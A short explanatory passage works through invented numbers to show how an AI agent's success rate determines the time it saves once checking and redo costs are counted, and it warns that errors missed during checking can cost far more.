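With invented values of h = 8, c = 1 and r = 3, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time saves 3.7 hours per job. At 40%, it saves only 0.4 hours, and below about 36% it takes more time than it saves. The formula assumes that the person catches every wrong result during the check. A missed error can waste far more than r hours if other people build on it before anyone notices.
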